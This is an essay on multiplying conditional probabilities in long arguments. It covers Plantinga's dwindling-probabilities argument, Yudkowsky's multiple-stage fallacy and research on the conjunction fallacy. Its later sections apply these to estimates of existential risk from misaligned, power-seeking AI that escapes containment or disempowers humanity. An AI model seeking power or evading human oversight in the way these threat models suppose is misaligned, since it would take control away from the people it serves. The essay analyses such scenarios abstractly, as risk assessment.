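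Plantinga thought that someone with only the historical case for Christianity should be agnostic, but he wasn't arguing that Christianity is false. He thought that Christians who know their beliefs to be true must know it in some other way, which he attributed to the Holy Spirit. In *Rationality and public evidence* (2001), a reply to Swinburne, he wrote that even a probability of 0.9 wouldn't be enough for belief. Someone who hears a forecast of a 90% chance of rain should believe that rain is very likely, which is different from believing that it will rain.

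Plantinga had multiplied conditional probabilities, so he didn't make the insurer's mistake. His critics looked for the fault elsewhere, including in the phrase "at least". Plantinga had illustrated the calculation with a party. Paul has a 0.9 probability of being there, and Eleonore has a 0.9 probability of being there if Paul is. The probability that both are there is 0.81, but Eleonore might also come without Paul. If she would come half the time when Paul is absent, her own probability of being there is 0.86.

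Swinburne, in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, complained that Plantinga acknowledged this point but did not use it. The Christian doctrines could be true even if one of the intermediate claims were false. God might, for instance, have endorsed what the church taught even though it wasn't a sensible extension of what Jesus taught. Swinburne didn't say how much probability such alternatives would add, and they can't avoid every claim on the list, since the doctrines themselves include God's existence and, on his account, the resurrection. Still, his objection exposes a gap, because Plantinga calculated a minimum of 0.35 when he needed a maximum to support his judgement that the evidence was much too weak for belief.

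Swinburne also argued that the later probabilities in a long argument can be very high. Suppose someone randomly samples 90 of 100 widgets and all 90 are red. Swinburne thinks 0.9 is a reasonable probability that all 100 are red. That figure must equal the probability that the 91st widget is red, times the probability that the 92nd is red if the 91st is, and so on up to the 100th, so these ten probabilities must average about 0.99. The widgets resemble the safeguards at the chemical plant, because each red one is evidence that the whole batch is red. Swinburne concluded that nothing useful follows from the length of an argument. A page of a good history of Julius Caesar may contain dozens of statements that are very probably all true, if they fit the evidence and each other well enough.

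Most astronomers think that Cygnus X-1 is a black hole. The philosopher William Lane Craig says this conclusion rests on a series of hypotheses, including that the laws of nature are the same there as here, that general relativity is correct, and that no other kind of object could produce the same X-rays. If each had a probability of only 90%, he says, the total probability would soon dwindle, and no scientist could reasonably conclude that Cygnus X-1 was probably a black hole. Craig infers that Plantinga's argument must contain a mistake, since the same reasoning would undermine science and history as well as theology.

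The example doesn't show that multiplying is a mistake. Six hypotheses at 90% multiply to 53%, so if the conclusion needs all six, an astronomer who is 95% sure of it can't consistently give each of them 90% given the others. She must be more confident in at least some of them, as she surely is that the laws of nature hold in Cygnus. The example is a good reason not to assume that 90% is a high probability for a step in an argument.

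Timothy McGrew raised a different objection in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004). As Craig explains it, Plantinga kept the evidence fixed while adding one claim after another, whereas a person making a historical case adds evidence along the way. She first considers whether God exists in light of general facts, such as the origin of the universe. She then considers the resurrection in light of new evidence, such as reports that people saw Jesus alive after his death. With the added evidence, all the claims together can be more probable than the first claim was at the start.

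Evidence can make a conjunction more likely than one of its parts was before. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that his sister is in town, and a 20% chance that she is at a particular café if she is in town, so the conjunction has a probability of 10%. Then a friend sends him a photograph of someone at the café who looks like his sister. If he had a 20% chance of receiving such a photograph if she were there, and a 0.1% chance if she weren't, his credence that she is in town and at the café should rise to about 96%. This is far above the 50% he first gave to her being in town. The rule that a conjunction is no likelier than any of its parts still holds, because his credence that she is in town has also risen, to about 98%.

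In *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018), Lydia McGrew puts the objection in terms of prior and posterior probabilities, which are a claim's probabilities before and after taking a piece of evidence into account. She says that Plantinga treated the prior probability of God's existence, based on general background knowledge, as an upper limit on the posterior probability of the resurrection. Her general point is correct, and it means that anyone who multiplies credences must base them all on the same evidence. A forecaster breaks this rule if she copies her first credence from an old survey and sets the others with this week's news in mind.

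But the order in which someone considers the evidence can't change her final probability. Swinburne accepted that if all the historical evidence were included from the start, the probabilities would dwindle as Plantinga described. The existence of God would then start with a higher probability, because the historical evidence would support it too. Whether the final probability is high depends on how strong that evidence is. Swinburne's later argument starts with a probability of one half for God's existence and, he says, relies on the historical evidence being very improbable if there is no God.

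Accounts differ on whether Plantinga conceded. He answered Timothy McGrew in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and Timothy and Lydia McGrew responded in *On the historical argument* (2006). Craig reports that Plantinga agreed with Timothy McGrew's analysis and said he had objected only to how Swinburne first presented his case. But Lydia McGrew wrote in *Pure philosophy of religion* (2010) that in their most recent exchange Plantinga still treated an agnostic's probability of about 0.5 for God's existence as an upper limit that evidence for a miracle couldn't raise.

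The philosopher Thomas Crisp revived the argument in 2009 in a form that avoids this mistake. As McGrew describes it, Crisp accepts that new evidence can in principle raise the probability of God's existence, and with it the ceiling on the probability of the resurrection, but he doubts that the historical evidence raises it much. The increase depends on how many times more likely that evidence is if some god exists than if none does. Crisp says that knowing only that a god exists gives us almost no idea what to expect, so he can't see why the ratio should be far above 1. Starting from a probability of 0.5, a ratio of 2 to 1 would raise the probability of God's existence to only about 0.67, and the resurrection could be no more probable than that. A ratio of 100 to 1 would raise it to 0.99.

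McGrew replies that a person can see that a ratio is large without knowing either number in it. She imagines getting an email from a stranger in Croatia who wants to discuss philosophy. She has no idea how likely any Croatian was to write to her, but if that kept her from concluding that one had, she could hardly ever conclude that she had heard from anyone. Similarly, she says, the ratio for the resurrection may be enormous because the disciples' testimony would be extremely improbable if there were no god. This is a fair answer to Crisp's claim that the ratio can't be judged, but it doesn't establish that the ratio is large. If hallucination, fraud or storytelling could easily account for the testimony, as sceptics think, the testimony isn't very improbable without a god, and the ceiling stays low.

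## Whether listing more stages biases the estimate downward

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early AI alignment researcher, thinks that people who break an event into stages, give each stage a probability and multiply tend to make the event look less likely than it is. He is objecting to the procedure itself, whereas Plantinga's critics objected to one list of claims. He first called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" and later renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an election forecast.

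### Silver's six stages of doom

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. In an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", he listed the stages Trump would have to get through: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of surviving each one, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

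When Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in March 2016, Trump had survived the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would survive the other two. Prediction markets put the chance at 74%. Yudkowsky took the market figure to mean roughly 90% for collecting enough delegates and 80% for winning the convention after that. Trump won the nomination.

Yudkowsky accepted that a low probability might have been reasonable in August. He criticised the figures for the last two stages, which can be wrong even if the total is right. If Silver had given 38% to each of the first four stages and 86% to each of the last two, his total would still have been about 1.5%, but his forecast for the last two stages would have matched the market.

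The gap between 25% and 74% is weaker evidence against Silver than it looks. By March the traders knew that Trump had survived four stages, how large his victories were, and which rivals he had left. Silver's 25% was an average over every way of surviving four stages, including barely surviving them. If that average was right, accurate markets could still have reached 74% or higher in up to about a third of those cases (25 divided by 74). So Silver may have been unlucky, although it is more likely that he made a mistake.

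Silver's later forecasts suggest that he had underestimated how much surviving the early stages should change his mind. According to New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016), he raised his estimate to about 5% in September 2015, and Fortune (2016) reports that it was 12 or 13% in early January. Iowa had not yet voted, so Trump could have survived two stages at most. With a 50% chance of surviving each of the four remaining stages, his overall chance would have been only 6%.

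The neuroscientist and election forecaster Sam Wang gave a different explanation in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016). He argued that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond the data without building a real statistical model. Silver later said that he had "acted like a pundit" and that his starting probability should have been 10 to 12%, which six stages at about 69% each would have produced. On Wang's account, a direct estimate made in the same way could have been just as wrong, because Silver was guessing when he had polls to use.

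### Supposing that a surprise has happened

Yudkowsky's first explanation for the low figure is that Silver hadn't fully assumed that Trump had passed the earlier stages. He suspected that Silver was judging Trump's chances of collecting delegates as they looked in August, when Trump had won nothing. Silver's team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose campaigns it considered flimsy. But a candidate who has made it through Iowa, New Hampshire and the winnowing of the field is no longer much like either of them. If Silver was still using that comparison for the last two stages, he made the same mistake as the insurer who kept her credence at 60% however many safeguards had failed.

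A forecaster can know that her credences should be conditional and still make this mistake. Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. He offers no measurements, but the effect has a plausible explanation. Someone who supposes that an unlikely premise is true may not revise the general assumptions that made it seem unlikely, and those assumptions also affect her credence in the next premise.

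She may also need to give more weight to people who disagree with her. An investor who has bet against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer, and lost each time, should hesitate before betting against it on Boeing, even if she had different reasons for each bet and can't find a flaw in any of them. Similarly, when someone who doubts Carlsmith's argument reaches his fifth premise, she should suppose that events have gone against her several times. She should then put more trust in what the people who expected those events think about the fifth premise. This is hard to do if she doesn't understand why they were right. The adjustment applies only where they gave the earlier premises higher credences than she did, since an event that everyone expected is no reason to prefer one forecaster to another.

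In 2023 an analyst checked reviewers' credences in Carlsmith's six premises for signs of such shared assumptions. The credences were positively correlated in 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a higher credence tended to give the other a higher one too. If the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4% of the time.

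The analyst told readers to put almost no trust in this test. The 15 correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same few people's answers. Even if the 0.4% figure were correct, it would be the probability of getting this result if only chance were at work, not the probability that chance produced the result. The analyst also wondered whether the test would have appeared if it had come out the other way.

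The analyst's data preparation adds to the doubt. The analyst left out one anonymous reviewer. Another reviewer, Nate Soares, had in effect given 95% to premises 2 and 3 together and 95% to premises 4, 5 and 6 together. The analyst split these figures evenly among the premises, which gave Soares about 97 or 98% on each of the five. With so few reviewers, one person with very high credences in five premises can make many pairs of premises look correlated.

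Even a sound version of the test wouldn't show that anyone's product was too low, because the correlations compare different people, whereas Yudkowsky's complaint is about how one person's credences fit together. Some reviewers may be gloomier than others about everything to do with AI. Answers on different premises would then be correlated whether the gloomy reviewers' credences were too high, the cheerful reviewers' were too low, or both. The correlations do matter to anyone who averages the reviewers' credences for each premise and multiplies the averages. The result will usually be lower than the average of the reviewers' own totals, for the same reason that the insurer's was too low.

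The analyst also used a mathematical result about logical inductors. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it spends longer computing. Suppose an efficient algorithm produces an endless list of statements, ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, which are all consistent with one another and with the reasoner's axioms. Let Pₙ stand for the reasoner's probabilities after n steps. Then

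Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ & ψ₂ & … & ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

Once the reasoner supposes that enough statements from the algorithm are true, it becomes almost certain of the next one, even if no statement follows logically from the others and the reasoner would have considered each unlikely on its own. Swinburne's example of the red widgets is similar, except that here the reasoner learns to trust a source of statements instead of a batch of widgets.

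The theorem shows that a good reasoner can find later claims more credible just because earlier claims from the same source were true. It doesn't specify how many true claims this takes. Carlsmith's list has only six premises, and the theorem is about what happens as a list grows without end. His premises are also not the output of a fixed algorithm. So the theorem supports raising later credences in principle, but gives no reason to change Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 to any particular figure.

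### Credences that stay near the middle

Yudkowsky argues that listing more stages lowers the total because people favour middling probabilities. If someone is never willing to go above 80%, you can get her total as low as you like by asking about more stages, even though she chooses every number herself. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable, because they have learned that events they call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time. In 2015, assigning 90% and 80% to Trump's last two stages would have sounded reckless to them. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

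In *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary dialogue largely written in 2014, Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that even letting people choose the factors themselves won't help, because the product falls with each factor they add. If projects of a certain kind sometimes succeed, a forecaster who lists everything that could go wrong with one needs a conditional credence close to 1 for each step. Yudkowsky thinks listing possible failures is useful for planning, but he would abandon multiplying informal probabilities for them, and he doesn't believe that adjusting the answer upward would fix the method.

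Memory errors could pull people's estimates towards the middle even if they aren't timid. Suppose a woman estimates a probability by recalling 100 similar cases, of which 95 were successes, and misremembers one case in ten. On average, she will correctly recall 85.5 of the successes and mistake 0.5 of the failures for successes, so her estimate will be 86%. If an argument has six premises and the right conditional credence for each is 95%, the right product is 74%. With 86% for each, she gets 40%.

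The same errors push low credences up. If only 10 of the 100 cases were successes, she will count 9 of them correctly and add 9 of the 90 failures, which gives her 18%. Three premises at 10% should multiply to 0.1%, but her product will be nearly six times as high. So a preference for middling numbers can raise the product as well as lower it. It lowers the product when the right credences are mostly above one half, as they usually are in a long argument with a likely conclusion.

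Four of Carlsmith's six credences are between 40% and 65%. They could reflect a habit of choosing middling numbers or careful thought about questions that really are uncertain. He was willing to use high numbers, since he gave 80% to one premise and 95% to another. Still, small errors in the same direction would matter, and nobody could find them by examining one premise at a time. If the right figures for the first five premises were one eighth higher than his, so that 40% became 45% and 80% became 90%, the total would rise from 5.1% to 9.3%.

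### The case for listing stages anyway

Yudkowsky argues that people supply the wrong credences, and sometimes that the conclusion doesn't need every stage on the list. He doesn't deny that the chain rule is valid. One has to check each estimate separately for these two faults.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended his estimate of the chance that cryonics would succeed, meaning that someone frozen after death would eventually live again. Yudkowsky had called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman had listed about 30 things that could go wrong, from the collapse of society to the failure of the company storing his body, and given each a probability. The result of such a calculation is very sensitive to small differences in these probabilities. If each of 30 possible failures has a 5% chance, given that none of the earlier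 ones happened, the chance of avoiding them all is 21%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 74%.

Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. The figure for the company's failure, for example, was the chance that it would go out of business given that society hadn't collapsed. He had also tried to imagine what earlier successes would imply. He gave a low probability to simulating his brain costing too much, because a world able to do it would probably have very cheap computers.

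But he agreed that it is hard to absorb so many imagined surprises, and called this a real downside of the method and a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how large the effect could be. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and including keeping him frozen. If it did, one possible reason was that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make it much more likely to develop the technology for revival. The commenter thought Kaufman should therefore lower nine of the ten remaining probabilities of failure. Kaufman had thought about cheap computers, but to catch every such connection he would have had to compare each of his 30 or so probabilities with all the earlier ones.

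Yudkowsky also accused Kaufman of ignoring alternative routes to success, an error Yudkowsky didn't think had mattered much in Silver's forecast. Kaufman answered that he knew of only one serious route, scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He put the chance of physical revival below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are toxic. Carlsmith makes a similar claim about his own premises, although he allows a percentage point or two for routes they leave out. If a list of stages leaves out only improbable routes, it biases the estimate downward only slightly.

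On middling credences, Kaufman admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a later version, though Yudkowsky still objected to that version. Kaufman also denied that he had wanted a low answer. He says he would have signed up for cryonics if the result had exceeded a threshold he chose before building the model.

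Kaufman thought the method was generally useful because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid planning too optimistically. Companies use it to predict what fraction of the people who see an advertisement will buy the product, by multiplying estimates for stages such as clicking and reaching the checkout. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure. But a company can count clicks and soon learns whether its forecast was right, while someone estimating the risk of existential catastrophe can do neither. The example therefore shows only that the arithmetic works with good inputs, which wasn't in dispute. Kaufman's better point is that two examples of failure are too few to condemn a method, and he asked readers for more examples of success and failure.

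Carlsmith knew about this exchange and acknowledged that all three errors Yudkowsky described might bias his own estimate. He also warned that a short list can hide conditions, and answered that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. He suggested that expanding his argument into many more premises might be valuable, because it could bring out further conditions hidden in the existing six. Yudkowsky would expect that exercise to lower the estimate whether or not the six premises hid any. Which of them is right depends on whether people make larger mistakes when they judge a whole conjunction or when they judge its parts.

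### Experiments on judging compound events

Much of the experimental evidence concerns people who judge the probability of all the stages together, which they often overestimate. In one experiment in Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red, putting the marble back after each draw, or on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red. Most preferred the seven draws, although they had a 48% chance of winning that bet and a 50% chance of winning the other.

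People made the opposite mistake when they needed only one success. They preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, even though that bet would have won 52% of the time. In both cases, they seemed to start from the chance of success on one draw and adjust it too little.

The participants could see that each draw had a 90% chance of success, so anyone who multiplied would have avoided the mistake. Bar-Hillel's result is therefore a reason to distrust direct estimates of a long conjunction. It doesn't show whether people who have to estimate the 90% themselves would choose 80% instead, so it doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint about middling credences.

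In the best-known experiments on conjunctions, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked people to rank statements by probability about Linda, a single, outspoken, very bright woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* reports that a great majority ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They called this error the conjunction fallacy. Their participants included doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

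*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, reproduces the effect. Some participants rated the probability that Linda was a bank teller, and others rated the probability that she was a feminist bank teller, on a scale from 1 ("extremely improbable") to 6 ("extremely probable"). The average rating was 2.43 for bank teller and 3.38 for feminist bank teller. A second round produced almost the same gap.

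Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts by 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would occur. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, even though it excluded suspensions that occurred without an invasion.

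Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the higher conditional probability then raises their estimate of the conjunction. If this is right, rating premises one at a time should help, because the forecaster has to give a conditional probability for each premise and then multiply them to get the probability of the whole. The professionals in Istanbul would have had to estimate how likely an invasion was before estimating how likely it was to end diplomatic relations.

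But the conditional figure can also be too high. Tversky and Kahneman note earlier work in which a strong causal link between two events biased people's judgements of conditional probability. A vivid account of how a trillion-dollar AI disaster could grow into the loss of all human control might lead a reader to give premise 5 too high a credence, and multiplying would carry that error into the total. So a person who rates premises separately could err in both directions, and the net effect isn't obvious.

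The conjunction fallacy is also less general than the Linda problem suggests. Costello and Watts point out in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) that people don't commit it for most conjunctions, and they attribute it to random variation in people's judgements. If a conjunction's true probability is close to that of one of its parts, small errors will sometimes lead people to judge the conjunction more probable than that part. Carlsmith's total of 5% is far below 40%, the lowest of his six credences, so errors that small would rarely put the total above a premise.

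There is surprisingly little data on how people's estimates of a conjunction compare with their estimates of its parts. *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) reviewed 4,080 articles from 1983 to 2016 that cited Tversky and Kahneman's paper. It found 272 with experiments on probability estimates, but only 37 of these reported figures for both parts and the conjunction. Even those 37 may not include the conditional credence, which a forecaster needs for the chain rule.

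### Unpacking an event into alternatives

Other experiments concern descriptions that list several ways for one event to happen. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler found that people give an event a higher probability when its description names some of the possibilities it covers, and they explained the results in *Support Theory* (1994). For example, people rate "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" as more likely than "death from a natural cause", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Listing the ways an event could fail to happen lowers its judged probability.

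Adding detail raises the estimate in these experiments, but the details are alternatives, any one of which is enough. Carlsmith's premises all have to be true for the catastrophe to happen, so they work as alternatives only for someone asking how humanity might avoid it. A person who considers six ways to avoid a disaster may therefore come to think that avoiding it is more likely. In this respect, support theory fits Yudkowsky's account of the multiple-stage fallacy and his complaint about Kaufman, who had divided the failure of cryonics into about 30 separate possibilities.

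The effect depends on which possibilities the description names. Edward Wisniewski and colleagues found no sign that naming examples of an event generally raises its judged probability, and naming atypical examples lowered it. Their explanation is that people think of typical cases when they hear a general description, so an odd example draws attention away from the cases that made the event seem likely. A list of far-fetched ways to avoid a catastrophe could therefore make avoiding it seem less likely. Other researchers found in 2023 that people underestimate a risk after learning the probability of each pathway to it. People may therefore react differently to numbers for each alternative than to a description alone.

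These experiments also differ from Carlsmith's procedure because participants judged the whole event after reading the list, rather than giving each item a conditional credence and multiplying. The results are a fairly good guide to how a list might affect a direct estimate. They apply less directly to separately rated premises, though a premise may itself cover several possibilities, and a forecaster may rate it higher or lower depending on which of them its wording brings to mind.

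None of the experiments described here tests Yudkowsky's claim about the number of stages. To test it, researchers would have to divide the same argument into, say, three, six and twelve conditional premises and randomly assign people to the versions. If the average product fell steadily as the list grew, the number of premises would be affecting the answer when it shouldn't. Some superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts) who rated Carlsmith's premises also gave a direct estimate, but comparing the product with that estimate is less informative. A lower product could mean that the premise credences are too low or that the direct estimate is too high for the reason Bar-Hillel found. To tell which, researchers would need to use events whose outcomes they could later check.

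## Catastrophe by routes the premises leave out

The parent who was expecting snow had a higher credence in having to stay home (about 0.194) than in having to do so after heavy snow had fallen and the school had closed (0.144), because other things could also keep her at home. In the same way, a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises in an argument for it is false. By the law of total probability,

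c(catastrophe) = c(catastrophe & every premise true) + c(catastrophe & at least one premise false).

If the premises together guarantee a catastrophe, as Carlsmith's do, the first term on the right is the product. The second term can't be negative, so to be consistent, a person must give the catastrophe at least the probability she gets by multiplying her own credences. But if she has overrated the premises, this lower bound may be too high.

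### Carlsmith's allowance for other routes

Carlsmith acknowledged that his 5% was a lower bound and gave examples of what it leaves out. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A misaligned system might get out into the world by accident, even though nobody would have found it attractive to deploy. A system that doesn't meet the definition of an APS system might seek power.

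He called his allowance of a percentage point or two for such routes "especially unprincipled". His credences imply a 94.9% chance that at least one premise is false, so adding one or two points means giving catastrophe a 1 or 2% chance in that case. This fits his remark that he would feel much less worried if he learned a premise was false.

In many of those futures, though, a takeover is nearly impossible, because APS systems never become feasible or people contain the damage. The routes he mentions mostly arise in futures where APS systems are feasible and premise 2, 3 or 4 is the first to fail. He gives those futures a total probability of 51.5%, so his allowance implies a chance of catastrophe in them of about 2 to 4%. A reader who expects dangerous systems to escape from laboratories, and so puts the chance of catastrophe in those futures at 10%, should add about five points, which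 doubles the total.

Carlsmith also deliberately limited his conclusion to misaligned AI that seeks power, so it excludes people who use obedient AI to seize power, and misaligned AI that ruins the future without seeking power. An estimate of the whole risk from AI would have to add these to his 5%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, got 30% by multiplying his own credences in the six premises, but predicted 35 to 40% for existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way.

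The excluded routes could account for much of the risk. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* models several categories of catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. It combines estimates for each category with the chance of recovering from it, and finds that existential catastrophe is about as probable if people keep control of AGI as if they lose it. If that is right, and people have a 70% chance of keeping control, then about 70% of the risk comes from futures in which they keep it.

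*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates misaligned AI from harmful use by people, failures within organisations and competition to deploy. These routes need different premises. Misuse, for example, may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended, and a premise about misalignment would be false in that case. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reject multiplying the same factors, such as capability and autonomy, for every route. They don't estimate a probability.

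### Soares's case that ruin is disjunctive

An argument is disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough for the outcome. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) applies this idea to AI risk as a whole. He puts the probability that misaligned AGI will ruin the world within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that survival is the narrow target, in reply to some readers who saw ruin as the narrow target and wondered how he could be so confident of it.

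His simplified model lists 16 things that have to go right. There has to be a way to use an early AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and a leading organisation has to know about it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time to build and align its system, and governments must not get in the way. Alignment researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they may have to do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The organisation also has to distinguish real solutions from fake ones under time pressure, recognise warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.

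If failing any one of these conditions leads to ruin, multiplying their probabilities lowers the estimated chance of survival. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, gets a 2.8% chance that humanity survives.

Soares anticipated the objection that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, mainly because a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He therefore thinks adding more conditions can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

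Suppose a forecaster in the chemical plant example has 10% credence that humanity is competent. If it is, each of the 16 conditions has a 98% chance of being met, and if it isn't, each has a 60% chance. Within each case, the conditions are independent. Her overall credence in each condition is 63.8%, and multiplying the 16 credences gives 0.08%. But the correct probability of meeting all 16 is about 7%, nearly a hundred times higher, and almost all of it comes from the competent case. The probability of ruin would still be about 93%, so Soares can accept the correlations and keep his conclusion.

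Soares's conclusion then depends on how unlikely competence is. He cites the American government's response to Covid-19, including its ban on private testing and its seizure of protective equipment that states had bought. He takes this as evidence that a frightening AI accident wouldn't lead to a sensible response. It is fair evidence that governments can mishandle a warning, but researchers also developed effective vaccines within a year, so the pandemic doesn't justify much confidence that every important institution will fail.

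The model also needs an unlisted premise, that missing a condition leads to ruin. A commenter objected that Soares treated an early rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. A defender answered that human intelligence isn't hard to beat. The program AlphaGo Zero, for example, surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of play against itself. But an AI that wanted to take over the world might need factories or soldiers, which a Go program doesn't. Carlsmith made this question a separate premise, the fifth, and put it at 40%.

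Soares also admits that strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. For instance, a good enough technical solution might make coordination between governments unnecessary. Some of his 16 conditions are therefore not strictly required, which makes survival more likely than the product of their probabilities.

### Avoiding a catastrophe and reaching a safe state

Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises lead readers to underestimate the risk because they describe how a catastrophe would come about. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, where good players think about positions they could expect to win from. For AI, that might mean the leading developers have agreed to slow down, safe systems help police dangerous ones, and alignment research has time to catch up. Lifland wanted forecasters to estimate how likely humanity is to reach a position like that and stay there.

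He expected the change to matter because people struggle to account for how many developers there could be. A reader who considers premise 4 may picture only one company and one system. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over. The chance that at least one does is 64%. Carlsmith's wording, "some deployed APS systems", already covers all of them, so a careful reader would account for this in her credence. Lifland worries that most readers won't, and that those who do will be unwilling to write down such a high number.

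Carlsmith replied that asking about an ideal outcome is too broad, because a forecaster would also have to consider misuse of well-behaved AI, disasters unrelated to AI, and futures that are mediocre without any obvious catastrophe. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland answered that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent them. This is a good reason to ask Lifland's question, but he had no measurements showing that asking it makes estimates higher or more accurate.

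A forecaster with consistent credences reaches the same answer whether she is asked about safety or ruin, as happened with Carlsmith's positive and negative versions. Suppose she sorts 1,000 imagined futures by Soares's conditions. The state of the world permits a safe outcome in 500 of them. Researchers solve alignment in 300 of those 500, and the organisations behave well enough in 210 of those 300. The chance of safety is therefore 21%, and the chance of ruin is 79%. The framing can affect her estimate only by changing the numbers she supplies. For example, she might answer 40% when asked about safety and 30% when asked about ruin. Every future in this model is either safe or ruinous, so the two answers should add up to 100%, and she has to change at least one of them, though she can't work out which from the arithmetic alone.

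Soares and Carlsmith disagree about framing, but also about how often people would recover from a failure. Rewording the question can't settle that second disagreement, and it affects the estimate. If people recover from half of the 790 failures, perhaps by shutting down the dangerous system in time, the risk of ruin falls from 79% to 39.5%.

### Why a list of routes can inflate the total

One critic of Soares argued that a single AGI project causes doom only if several conditions all hold, but that any one of the many projects people will attempt could be the one that does. The AGI must have goals that give it a reason to take over, its developers must fail to align it, and it must gain access to the outside world and be powerful enough to succeed. For the first project, the critic gave these conditions probabilities of 35%, 25%, 75% and 80%, each given the earlier ones, which multiply to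 5.25%. A much more pessimistic set of figures still gave less than 50%.

The critic's overall estimate was about 25%, higher than the 5.25% for the first project, because there will probably be many projects. Five or six independent projects at 5.25% each would produce that total. The critic expected far more projects, but also expected their outcomes to be highly correlated and developers to get better at alignment with practice. The 25% is therefore a judgement about how these effects balance, and the four-step calculation supports only the figure for the first project.

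The critic also pointed out that some of Soares's conditions are close to certain. One is that people who work on alignment should be closely involved in building AGI, which the critic thought had more or less happened already. The number of conditions is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to meet them all.

Adding up routes to disaster can mislead just as badly. For two routes,

c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A & B).

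The last term removes the futures in which both happen, which would otherwise count twice. Suppose someone lists ten routes and gives each a probability of 8%. Adding them gives 80%. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 57%, and if they all occur in the same futures, it is 8%. Overestimating each route inflates the total further. If the right figure for each is 2%, the total can't be above 20%, however the routes overlap.

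Another writer called this the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, because people who prefer middling probabilities overestimate each unlikely route and so inflate the sum. The writer had rarely seen anyone do the addition, and more often saw people say only that the case for doom is disjunctive, leaving the listener to imagine a large total. The argument goes wrong only if some routes are given too high a probability or counted twice.

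Forecasters also have to make the same assumptions about policy for every route. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful AI models to governments and trusted companies, which could reduce misuse by criminals but increase the risk that a few people gain too much power. A forecaster who assumes open access when she estimates misuse, and tight control when she estimates the concentration of power, will get a high figure for both, although no single future has both policies. If she makes the opposite assumptions, both figures will be too low. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), current methods often analyse each pathway to harm separately, which makes it hard to model how pathways combine and amplify one another.

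### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) begins with four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so. In an alignment story, extremely powerful AI exists but has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. In an oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy humanity.

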